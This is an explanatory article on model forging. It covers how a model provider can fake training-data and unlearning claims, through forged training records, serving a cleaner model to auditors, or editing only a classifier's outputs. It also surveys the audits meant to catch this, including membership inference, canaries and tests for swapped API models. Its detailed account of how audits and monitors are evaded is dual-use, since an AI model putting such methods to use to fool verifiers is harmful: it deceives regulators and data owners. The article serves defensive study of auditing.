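# Model forging attacks: how a fake model can pass as a genuinely trained one

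## What a claim about training data says, and how it can be checked

Model forging means making a machine-learning model appear to come from a dataset or training process that it did not come from. The forger is the model's provider, who trains the model, runs it and makes claims about it. The verifier wants to check those claims and may be a data owner, an auditor, a regulator or an expert in a court case.

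Suppose a woman asks a photo-sharing company to delete a picture of her face. The company deletes the file and tells her that its face-recognition model no longer depends on it. She can see that the picture is gone from her account, but she can't inspect the model in the same way. The company also has a reason not to retrain the model, because retraining costs money.

Clarifai, a US facial-recognition company, made a similar statement in April 2026. The dating site OkCupid had given it nearly three million user photos in 2014 without telling the users. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai certified to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and told Representative Lori Trahan's office on 16 April that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing,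 and both statements may well be true. But an outsider cannot tell from them whether a later model descends from a deleted one. The Next Web raised that possibility but could not confirm it or rule it out.

### Why the law cares

The right the woman invokes comes from Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A person can have personal data erased "without undue delay" if, for example, the holder no longer needs the data, processed them unlawfully, or relied on consent the person has withdrawn. There are exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal claims and some scientific research. Article 17 does not mention models or their parameters, so whether erasure must extend to trained models is a matter of interpretation. Most researchers who study deletion from models assume that it does.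 The text may also change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a position on simplifying data protection rules, and negotiations are still to come.

In the United States, the FTC polices what companies tell people about their data. The FTC announced that its settlement with OkCupid and Match Group Americas permanently bans both companies from misrepresenting the extent to which they collect, use or delete personal information. The settlement does not order anyone to delete data, as Law360 pointed out in *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. Such a ban can be enforced only if someone can find out that a statement about deletion is false.

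The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The official form is the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to verify compliance, and a provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the content itself, but it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel. Providers therefore publish claims about their training data that nobody routinely checks against the data.

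### Two claims

In its reply to the woman, the company claims that it could just as well have ended up with its present model by training without her picture, a training run that never took place. Deleting the file does not make this true, because the picture has already affected the model.

The claim "We trained this model only on dataset D" means that every step of the actual training run used only examples from D. A single step on a pirated book outside D makes the claim false. The starting point also matters, because a model built from someone else's finished model is influenced by the data used to train that earlier model. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, accept a record of training as evidence only if training began from random values.

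Both claims are about the past, but the verifier has only what exists now, such as a model to query or files from the provider.

### One step of training and the record it leaves

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as w. Training starts from random parameters and improves them in small steps. At each step the provider takes a batch, a small group of training examples, and computes a loss for each example, a number that is larger the worse the model's answer. Calculus then gives the gradient of each loss: the direction in which a change of parameters would raise that loss fastest. The provider averages the gradients over the batch and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

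$$w' = w - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w; x_i, y_i)$$

Here b is the number of examples in the batch, x_i is an example, y_i is its correct label, 𝓛 is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The change from w to w' is one update. Developers train large models with refinements of this rule that still average over the batch.

Averaging makes forging conceivable. Suppose a model has a single parameter, w = 1, with learning rate η = 0.1, and a batch of two examples whose gradients are 2 and 6. The average gradient is 4, so the new parameter is 0.6. Two other examples with gradients 3 and 5 would also have given 0.6, so no one can tell from the new parameter which pair the provider used. Real models have millions or billions of parameters that must all match at once, which makes it far harder to find a different batch that gives the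 same result.

During training the provider can save copies of the parameters, known as checkpoints. The checkpoints, together with the batches said to connect them and settings such as η, make up a training record. A verifier who receives one can run a replay check. The verifier loads a checkpoint w_t, applies the update rule g to the batch B_t listed for that step, and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the record. The step passes if

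$$d\big(w_{t+1},\; g(w_t, B_t)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where d is a distance between two sets of parameters, usually the ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions, and ε is the tolerance.

An honest record needs some tolerance because computers round. Adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and the order used on a graphics processor depends on which routine runs fastest on that machine. Suliman and colleagues trace the small differences between repeated runs to this kind of automatic tuning. Recomputing an honest step produces a distance called the reproduction error, while substituting a batch produces a distance called the forging error. A verifier would like the tolerance ε to fall between the two.

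The replay check comes from proof-of-learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues designed to let a model's owner show that they had done the work of training it. A pass shows that the step was plausible, but the provider's claim was about what actually happened. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) makes this limit explicit in its definition, which says that a model "could come from" a dataset exactly when a valid record connects them.

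### Removing data, and testing whether it has gone

Unlearning is the removal of chosen training data's influence from a model. The exact form is retraining from scratch without the data. A method known as SISA reduces the computation by splitting the dataset into separate parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. A deletion request then requires retraining only the small model trained on that record. Even this can take too much computation for some providers.

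Random starting values and random batches make every training run come out differently, so a definition of exact unlearning has to account for that randomness. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, define it through probabilities: if A is the training algorithm and D_r the data that remain, the unlearned model must be a random draw from the models that A produces on D_r. They treat this as equivalent to requiring that the model be in the set of models A can produce on D_r, but the second requirement is weaker. Forging exploits the fact that A can produce some of the same models on the full data, so a model's being in the set doesn't show which data the provider used.

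Approximate unlearning skips the retraining and edits the parameters directly. In one method, amnesiac machine learning, the provider records how much each batch changes the parameters during training, and later subtracts the changes that came from the deleted data. This is fast, but Thudi and colleagues point out that the deleted examples also influenced every later update, because the provider computed those updates from parameters the examples had already changed. Other methods train the model further until it answers as if it had never seen the data. Approximate unlearning is usually judged by how closely the model's parameters or answers match those of a retrained model.

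The standard tool for someone outside the company is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given example was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident, and to have a lower loss, on examples they trained on, and the test uses that difference to guess whether the example was included. To check that a record was deleted, the verifier runs the test after the deletion and counts the record as forgotten if the test classes it as unseen.

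Membership inference and the replay check can contradict each other. Suppose a membership inference test indicates that the woman's picture was in the training data, and the company answers with a training record that passes the replay check but does not include the picture. Suliman and colleagues describe this as a way for a dishonest provider to refute a true finding. If the record were forged, a court that trusted it over the test would wrongly decide for the company.

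### Where the idea came from, and what people call it

Thudi and colleagues introduced forging in 2021 while trying to define unlearning. Shumailov and colleagues had just shown that an attacker can steer a training step by choosing which examples go into the batch, and so can stop or distort learning without altering any example. Thudi's group used the same method to imitate a step that had already happened, but chose the examples from a different dataset. Their forging map takes a valid record on dataset D, keeps every checkpoint, and replaces the batches with batches from another dataset D' so that the record still passes with tolerance ε. If D' is D without the woman's picture, the company can hand over a record of "retraining" on D' without changing the model. The paper also proves that such substitute batches exist, under conditions on how the data arise.

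Proof-of-learning was designed to stop a different attacker, a thief who has stolen a finished model and has no record of its training. Thudi's group compare that record to an album of photographs taken while someone builds a Lego castle. The thief has only the castle and must fake the entire album, while a dishonest owner already has the real album and only needs to retouch some of the pictures.

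The proof-of-learning literature uses "spoofing" for the thief's approach, which is to invent a record for a finished model. "Data forging" usually means the owner's approach of swapping batches in a genuine record, and Suliman and colleagues use it this way. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) uses "data forging" in another sense. In that paper, the provider crafts the training data and then trains on it honestly, so the record contains no false batches, but the model passes an audit and behaves badly afterwards. "Model forging" is the umbrella term for all three approaches.

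Data poisoning can also involve doctored training data, but the provider is the victim. An outsider slips harmful examples into data that the provider collects, and the provider wants to catch them. Luck and colleagues stress that much changes when the provider is the attacker. A poisoner usually controls a limited share of the data, whereas a dishonest provider can corrupt all of it or set the parameters by hand. Defences against poisoning don't work against a dishonest provider, because they rely on the provider to run them.

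### What a verifier sees and what a provider controls

A dishonest provider knows the real data, holds the real checkpoints and writes the record the verifier reads. It can show an auditor one model and serve the public another. It can also choose which test results to publish, which matters because the tests disagree. Xue and colleagues cite work by Jeon and colleagues in which the same model passed one check of unlearning and failed another. But the provider does not control the verifier's own calculations. The verifier can choose the questions to put to the model, recompute steps on separate hardware and set the tolerance.

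How useful that is depends on the verifier's access. A verifier with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Others may also see the activations (the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an answer), the parameters, or a training record.

Providers who want to keep all of this secret can use cryptography instead. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the hidden model or data so that nobody can change them later unnoticed. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the hidden material is true and reveals nothing else about it. Luck and colleagues describe an insurance company that must show an auditor that its model for deciding claims is accurate, without handing the model over.

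| What the verifier sees | What the verifier can do | The forgery to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Question the model, run membership inference | A model adjusted to answer as if it had never seen the data |
| Internal activations | Look for traces that the outputs hide | A model adjusted to hide them from the particular test in use |
| Parameters | Measure the distance to a model retrained without the data | An unchanged or barely edited model, with the argument that other data could have produced it |
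| Training record | Run the replay check | A genuine record with replaced batches, or an invented record |
| Cryptographic proof | Confirm that a stated computation ran on committed data | Genuine training on data, an order or random values picked to give a desired result |

More access generally gives stronger evidence. Xue and colleagues judge checks on parameters more reliable than checks on behaviour, though they take more resources and need a provider willing to grant access. Cryptographic checks are an exception, because the verifier may see neither the data nor the parameters and still learn something definite about the computation. The woman with the deleted picture can examine only the model's outputs unless a regulator or a court steps in.

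## Why a model's outputs cannot prove what it was trained on

Suppose a regulator takes up the woman's case and sends the face-recognition service a few hundred test photographs. The company wants to keep its present model, model A, which was trained on her picture. It also has a model B, which it trained without the picture. The company uses B to answer the regulator's requests and A to answer everyone else's.

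### The two-model argument

The regulator ends up with a list of questions and answers. An honest company that had switched to B for everybody would have produced its list the same way, by running the questions through B. If the answers involve some randomness, the two lists still have the same probability distribution. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help, since those answers have the same distribution too.

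Whatever test T the regulator applies, this list is its input. Inputs with the same distribution give verdicts with the same distribution, so

$$\Pr[T \text{ accuses} \mid \text{B for the regulator, A for the public}] = \Pr[T \text{ accuses} \mid \text{B for everyone}]$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which the test flags honest companies. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest companies therefore catches this dishonest one 1% of the time, so the regulator would do as well by flagging 1% of companies at random. Better statistics or more questions don't help, because the equation holds for every T.

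*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes this threat for cloud services, where a data owner hands over data and afterwards sees only predictions. A dishonest server can "fork" the model, claiming to have deleted the data from one copy while still serving another copy from which nothing was deleted. The server can also cheat earlier by presenting a model that was never trained on the owner's data and then claiming to remove the data from it, which would invalidate any test that compares predictions before and after deletion. The paper's defense uses trusted hardware to tie each prediction to a committed model, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on outputs alone.

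### Recognising the verifier, and paying for B

The equation holds only if the company sends every one of the regulator's questions to B. Suppose the regulator hides 50 test queries in ordinary traffic, and the company's filter recognises each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The filter catches all 50 with probability

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

so about 92% of the time at least one query reaches model A.

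A single stray answer doesn't convict anyone, though. A and B learned from nearly the same photographs and will agree on most questions. The regulator needs a question on which they disagree, and needs to know both answers, for instance by asking once openly and once in disguise. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a formula for this kind of check. They study audits of fairness, where a provider alters some of its answers to look less biased:

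$$\Pr[\text{detected}] = 1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

Here n is the number of audit questions and m is the number whose answers the provider alters. The auditor already knows the true answers to k of the questions, and q is the chance that the provider fails to spot one of these. With two models, m is the number of questions on which A and B disagree. For q = 0.05 and k = 50, the probability is 0.92, as before, if they disagree on every question, but only 0.12 if they disagree on 5% of them. Deleting one photograph would probably change far fewer than 5% of the answers.

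The worked example also assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, but a company that recognises the regulator's account recognises all 50 queries at once. Even ordinary-looking queries can reveal an auditor if the provider tracks where they come from. Godinot and colleagues recount a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. According to the report, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for when investigating scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found.

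Godinot's group proposes making the provider answer many more questions than the auditor needs. A cryptographic technique called private information retrieval then lets the auditor read the answers it wants without revealing which ones. The provider has to falsify many more answers to be safe, which raises its risk of altering one that the auditor can check. But a provider with a complete model B can answer every question from B, so the auditor still needs known answers from the public service for comparison.

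Retraining to produce B is the expense the photo company wanted to avoid, and once it has paid for B, it gains almost nothing by continuing to serve A. Using both models to deceive the verifier makes more sense when the disputed data are valuable, such as a large collection of pirated books that makes A noticeably better. A provider that can't afford B can edit A's answers so that A seems to have forgotten the data. This is possible because, as *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out, every prediction the verifier sees comes from the provider under audit.

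### Audits for a swapped model

Customers of large language models have a similar problem with the costs reversed. They pay for an expensive model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and the provider can save money by answering from a cheaper model. Research on detecting this substitution gives a good idea of what black-box tests can do, though the auditor is better placed than the woman's regulator because the auditor usually has a trusted copy of the advertised model.

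Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends about 25 prompts, collects around ten answers to each from the API, and generates as many from the trusted copy. For any two answers to the same prompt, let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the API's answers Q and the reference answers P is then

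$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The test statistic is large when answers from the same source resemble one another more than they resemble answers from the other source. In simulations, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The differences included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory.

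The group then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave different answers from the published weights, and some were as far off as a different model would have been. This doesn't establish fraud, since an undisclosed quantization or a badly implemented setting would also cause such differences.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider a provider that tries to avoid detection by comparing incoming prompts with known benchmark questions and sending any match to the genuine model. This is the two-model strategy again. They also randomly mixed in answers from a quantized model. When these made up 20% of the answers, the power of the equality test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. Text classifiers were no better than guessing at telling full-precision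 models from quantized ones. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method available to users was reliable against a determined adversary.

Later audits use questions that look like ordinary traffic. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take prompts from real conversations and send each one to the API only once. For every prompt, they generate 100 answers from their own copy of the model and rank the API's answer among them by how predictable its words are. If the two models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from bottom to top. The test detected many substitutions but failed on 8-bit quantized versions of Gemma and Mistral. The researchers had not tried it against a provider who knew how it worked.

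*KBF* (2026) describes an audit that uses factual questions near the edge of a model's knowledge, where different models tend to give different answers. The auditor compares a suspect reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API, so they don't need a copy of the weights. The audit detected all 155 substitutions tried across 16 endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

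Honest providers cause trouble as well, because they run the same model with different settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore look for individual answers that seem out of place whatever the settings. Their audit runs each answer through a trusted copy of the advertised model and computes

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where s_t is how surprising the token at position t is to that copy, H_t is the surprise it would expect on average, and σ_t² is the variance. The auditor adjusts one setting, the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, until the scores of the whole batch of answers centre on zero. This absorbs most of the harmless variation. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the advertised model would produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate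 configurations.

The audit's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest commercial endpoints. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, its power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The Gao and Zhu tests, recalibrated for the same range of honest settings, detected nothing in the comparisons Mei's group ran at that substitution rate. But the audit rarely detected the previous release of the Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform, when it replaced the new one on long answers (power at most 0.07).

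These are good results against a provider that mixes models at random. In the simulations, each request had the same chance of going to the substitute, whoever sent it, so the results don't measure performance against a provider that recognises the auditor. A pass also doesn't certify the rest of the traffic. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, makes this point about Gao's test, which compares only the samples that the auditor collected.

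The woman's regulator also lacks a trusted copy of the company's model retrained without her picture. To train one itself, the regulator would need the company's data and methods, and even then, different random choices would produce a different model. So the regulator has to look for traces of the picture in the model's answers, usually by membership inference.

### Membership inference without a baseline

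A membership inference test might find that the model has an unusually low loss on the woman's picture. "Unusually" means compared with models that never saw it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, write the false-positive rate as

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\big]$$

where D₀ is the training data without the example x, f is a model trained on D₀, T(f, x) is the test score and S is the range of scores that leads to an accusation. The probability runs over all the models that training without x might have produced. Researchers can estimate it in the laboratory by training many models. An outsider facing a commercial model has one model, doesn't know D₀, and could rarely afford to retrain even if they did.

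Running the test on other examples instead of other models can give a badly wrong false-positive rate, as Zhang and colleagues show. This approach takes data that the model was certainly not trained on and counts how often the test flags it as training data. Suppose that half of all models trained without x happen to have a low loss on x, while every model has a high loss on every other unseen example. The estimate from the other examples is zero, but the true false-positive rate is 50%.

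For real unseen data, a publisher can use articles that appeared after the model's training ended, but these cover new events, and the model may do worse on them for that reason alone. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference. But that works only for articles from around the cutoff, and the provider may have copied the publisher's site years earlier.

Authors might instead compare how a model responds to their published text and to drafts they never released. Zhang's group counter with a hypothetical in which J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally well have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that was never trained on the books would still assign a far higher probability to "Harry Potter", because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles repeat the name. A fair comparison would require rewriting the web as if Rowling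 had chosen the other name, then training the model again.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured this problem in news articles, where sites often print lightly altered copies of the same agency story. They trained language models further on news articles, sometimes including a given article and sometimes only its near-duplicates. Using models that had seen neither the article nor its near-duplicates, they set a membership inference test to a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. When only near-duplicates were in the training data, the test wrongly identified the missing article as training data 99.7% of the time. It wrongly identified articles without near-duplicates at about the expected rate. Removing the closest copies and retraining didn't solve the problem, because looser copies still triggered the test.

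So a positive result can show that the model saw something very similar to a particular record. For the woman, that might be a cropped version of her photograph on someone else's page. In experiments with image classifiers, Liu and colleagues also found that close copies largely hid whether the exact image had been in the training data. Even without copies, a provider has some grounds for denying that it used the record. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that, unless the training data cover an entire population, an apparent match may belong to another person with the same known characteristics.

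Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) built the missing baseline in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, choosing by coin flip. They compared the result with the institute's own released model, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replaced pieces.

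For previously unseen documents that appeared in training only once, the pre-planned test detected 3.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%. A refined score raised this to 8.8%, and setting separate thresholds for each kind of document raised it to 31.4%. All these figures depend on a comparison model that no outsider would have. The test did better with repetition, detecting most of the research papers in the training data once the model had seen them between four and eight times.

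A collection of documents gives much stronger evidence than a single item, such as one photograph. With 13 matched pairs of inserted and held-out documents, there was an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted group, at a 5% false-positive rate. Reaching the same detection rate took 14 pairs when the comparison model had seen the data in a different order, and 87 when the comparison model was the published checkpoint from before the final stage. A newspaper with thousands of articles might therefore be able to show that a model trained on them, provided it has suitable unpublished articles for comparison.

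### Planted examples and verbatim copies

The false-positive rate becomes calculable if the data owner supplies the randomness. Zhang's group give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article before putting it online. Later the publisher ranks the possible numbers by the model's loss and accuses the provider if the real one is among the k lowest. For any fixed model, at most k numbers can hold the top k places. If the choice of number had no effect on the model, the chance that it falls in one of those places satisfies

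$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where |𝒳| is the number of possibilities. With a billion nine-digit numbers and k = 1,000, that is at most one in a million. Nobody has to retrain anything, because the probability comes from the publisher's draw.

Such a planted example is called a canary. The publisher must choose it uniformly at random, and it must be meaningless enough that nobody writes about it, or the Harry Potter problem returns. The publisher must also plant it before the provider collects the data, so it can't help the woman now. A provider that strips hidden strings from web pages will remove the canary but keep the article. Watermarking instead spreads the signal through the text, using a secret random key to favour certain words. Zhang's group cites work that detected a watermark even when only 5% of the training text carried it.

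The third approach, extraction, needs no preparation. If a short prompt makes a model reproduce a long and distinctive passage word for word, the match is unlikely to be chance. Zhang's group estimate the false-positive rate roughly as the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Reproducing several sentences from a newspaper article is therefore strong evidence that the model was trained on that text, but continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence of training on any particular text. The model may still have learned the passage from a quotation elsewhere, so extraction is better at showing that the text was in the training data than at showing which copy the provider used. It also doesn't work on some kinds of model, such as a face-recognition system that returns names or similarity scores instead of photographs.

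*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes to control the share of mistakes among the examples that a test identifies as training data. It uses conformal inference, a family of methods that make few assumptions about how the data are distributed. These methods generally need calibration examples comparable to the ones being tested, so finding suitable unseen data is still difficult.

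### Why a clean result proves so little

If there is an even chance before the test that the model saw the document, then at the 3.8% detection rate from the OLMo experiment, a positive result raises the probability to 79%. A negative result lowers it only to 49%, because the test misses 96% of the documents that the model saw. A negative result from a stronger test would lower the probability further, but only if the answers came from the model that the public uses. By the two-model argument, a provider can have a different model answer the test.

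This weakness affects positive evidence less. If a planted number ranks near the top, or a long passage comes out word for word, the provider can't explain it away by pointing to a second model that gives cleaner answers. It can still dispute the finding, perhaps with a forged training record, and *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) studies attempts to refute membership claims made against real models. But the data owner needs only one convincing trace. A provider that wants to show it did not use the data would have to rule out every trace in every model it serves, which no list of answers can do. It would need other evidence, such as a training record or a cryptographic proof.

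## Imitating deletion without removing what was learned

Training a second model without the deleted data takes as much computation as honest retraining. The face-recognition company can avoid that computation by keeping model A and changing only how A responds to the pictures the company promised to delete. Which responses the company has to change depends on how the usual tests measure forgetting.

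### What the usual tests count as forgetting

In the simplest test, the verifier sends the deleted examples to the model and measures its accuracy on them. The expected result depends on the type of request. A class request covers a whole category, such as every picture of one person, and a model retrained without that category should almost never name it. A sample request covers particular examples and leaves others of the same class in place. If the woman deletes one picture and leaves fifty, an honestly retrained model will probably still recognise her in the deleted one. A single answer, right or wrong, therefore doesn't show whether the company removed the picture. The verifier has to check whether accuracy on the deleted pictures has fallen to the level for unseen ones, which takes many pictures.

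Confidence should fall in a similar way, but a provider can lower the confidence scores without touching anything else.

Membership inference should class deleted examples as unseen, but its results can change very little even when the provider is honest. In *SMS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a membership test before and after exact unlearning. The test's detection rate for the deleted examples fell only from 63.9% to 57.6% on handwritten digits, and from 58.4% to 53.9% on celebrity faces. A dishonest provider can produce a much clearer change. In *Really Unlearned?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model a little further until its answers on three training pictures matched its answer on an unseen picture of the same class. The membership test no longer classed the three pictures as training data, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changed.

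Relearning time is a less direct test. The verifier trains the model on the deleted data again and counts how long it takes to regain its old accuracy. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) treats a short time as a sign that information remained, and describes an index that compares two relearning times:

$$\text{AIN} = \frac{\text{relearning time of the unlearned model}}{\text{relearning time of a model retrained without the data}}$$

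A value near 1 counts as successful unlearning, and a much lower value suggests leftover information. Calculating the denominator requires the retrained model. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, data owners don't have that model, which they also need to interpret accuracy and membership scores. The verifier must also be able to train the model, which black-box access doesn't allow.

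Fast recovery can also occur when deletion wasn't faked. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that even models retrained without the data could regain high accuracy on it with minor changes, because they had started from a pretrained model that already contained the relevant features.

A planted marker, like a canary, lets a data owner test deletion without a retrained model. In a backdoor test, the owner stamps a pattern on some pictures and gives them a wrong label, so the model learns to give that label whenever the pattern appears. The owner then requests deletion of those pictures and counts them as forgotten if the pattern stops working, although this shows only that the model has lost the marker.

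### Changing the answers and keeping the representation

Most of an image classifier's layers turn a picture into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation. Similar pictures get similar representations. A small final layer then uses the representation to score each class. Most of what the model has learned about faces is in the layers that produce the representation.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu show in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that a provider can pass output tests without changing those layers. To fake the deletion of a class, the provider adjusts only the final classifier, so that the model stops naming that class but still answers well on everything else. To fake the deletion of individual samples, it leaves the model unchanged. The service recognises the exact pictures listed in the request and returns the kind of answer the model gives to unseen pictures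 of the same class.

The experiments used CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and FaceScrub, a collection of faces labelled by identity. The models were ResNets, a common design for image recognition, with 18, 34 and 50 layers respectively. A class request covered one class or person, and a sample request covered 10% of the training pictures. The table gives the share of deleted pictures that each model or service classified correctly.

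| Dataset and request | Original model | Retrained without the data | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, class | 99.2% | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR100, class | 97.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| FaceScrub, class | 99.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR10, sample | 98.9% | 92.5% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR100, sample | 98.0% | 74.9% | 76.8% |
| FaceScrub, sample | 99.2% | 93.2% | 94.0% |

Three output tests checked the results using accuracy, membership inference, and the difference between answers before and after the claimed deletion. Averaged over the tests and datasets, the deceptions passed 97.0% of the time for class requests and 97.7% for sample requests. The lowest rate was 94.2%, for the membership test on FaceScrub identities. On CIFAR10, adjusting the classifier took about nine seconds and preparing the substitute answers took about one second, compared with almost twenty minutes for retraining.

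The tests failed together because they all start from the same answers. The two-model argument covered answers with exactly the same distribution as honest ones, and Zhou, Zhu and Liu extend it to answers that only come close. Suppose that, for any question, no outcome is more than ε more or less likely than it would be from an honest provider. After T questions, the rates at which a test accepts the honest and dishonest providers can then differ by at most

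$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T \le T\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.001 and 100 questions, that is less than ten percentage points. Asking more questions can therefore help expose an imperfect imitation, but only if some of them reach its imperfections. An obvious imperfection in the deception for sample requests is that it matches only exact entries on a list, so a cropped copy of a deleted picture would presumably reach the unmodified model. The paper didn't test altered copies, and a provider could try to match them too.

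An honest provider that runs a published unlearning method can also end up with a model much like the one with the adjusted classifier, with most of what it learned from the woman's pictures still in place. In experiments on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that existing unlearning algorithms mostly changed the last layer and kept the original representation. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), linear probes (very simple classifiers) trained on the internal features of unlearned models recovered classes that the models appeared to have forgotten. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, likewise found that several unlearned models, unlike a retrained model, could still recognise a forgotten class internally, and that output tests missed this.

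### A check on the internal representation

Zhou, Zhu and Liu propose a check that compares the original model with the one the provider submits after deletion. The verifier runs both on the same pictures and records their activations. For class requests it uses the layer just before the classifier, and for sample requests all the earlier blocks of layers, since traces of individual pictures tend to spread across them. It takes four measurements for each picture:

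- Activation route shift measures the change in which units are active and which are among the most active tenth.
- Representation shift is the cosine distance between the two lists of activations, which grows with the angle between them.
- Neighbourhood persistence gap compares the ten reference pictures nearest to the deleted one before and after. If six are the same, the two lists contain 14 different pictures between them, so the overlap is 6/14 and the gap is 8/14, or about 0.57.
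- Manifold rank drop measures how close the picture lies to its nearest reference picture of the same class, ranks that closeness against the closeness found among the reference pictures, and records how far the rank falls.

Large values are not enough, because any further training moves the representations of all pictures to some extent. The verifier therefore takes an equal number of pictures that the provider was supposed to keep, matching them by class for sample requests. For each measurement j, with S_j(x) as the standardised score of picture x, it computes

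$$G_j = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{deleted}} S_j(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{retained}} S_j(x)$$

A shift that affects both groups equally cancels out. In a controlled experiment, leaving out the retained pictures reduced the check's accuracy from 99.1% to 84.2% for class requests and from 95.7% to 77.4% for sample requests.

The verifier must also decide whether G_j is larger than chance would explain. For this it uses a permutation test: it shuffles the labels "deleted" and "retained" among the pictures 1,000 times and recomputes the four gaps after each shuffle. If the model treated the two groups alike, the real labels should give nothing unusual. With μ_j and σ_j as the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled gaps, the standardised result is

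$$Z_j = \frac{G_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The final score is the second-largest of the four Z values. The verifier computes the same score for every shuffle and accepts the deletion if the real score is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. Each shuffle applies to all four measurements at once, which preserves the correlations between them. For example, a picture that moves a long way will often also change neighbours.

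The second-largest value can exceed the threshold only if at least two measurements do, so a single odd measurement can't determine the outcome. Requiring all four to exceed it would reject too many honest deletions, because unlearning methods affect the measurements differently. On sample requests, SSD, a method that weakens selected parameters, had an average Z value of only 0.96 for the change in active units but 1.98 for the fall in rank. Amnesiac unlearning instead had its largest value for active units. Using the second-largest value gave an accuracy of 99.1% for class requests and 95.7% for sample requests, compared with 94.5% and 90.1% for the largest value and 91.9% and 86.4% for the smallest.

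In the main experiments, the check averaged 98.9% accuracy on class requests and 94.9% on sample requests across two exact and four approximate unlearning methods. It rejected 99.5% of the class deceptions and 99.8% of the sample deceptions. *TruVRF* (2024), an earlier internal check that uses gradients, rejected only 15.7% and 79.6%. Its gradients depend partly on the error in the model's output, so adjusting the classifier changes them even if the representation stays the same.

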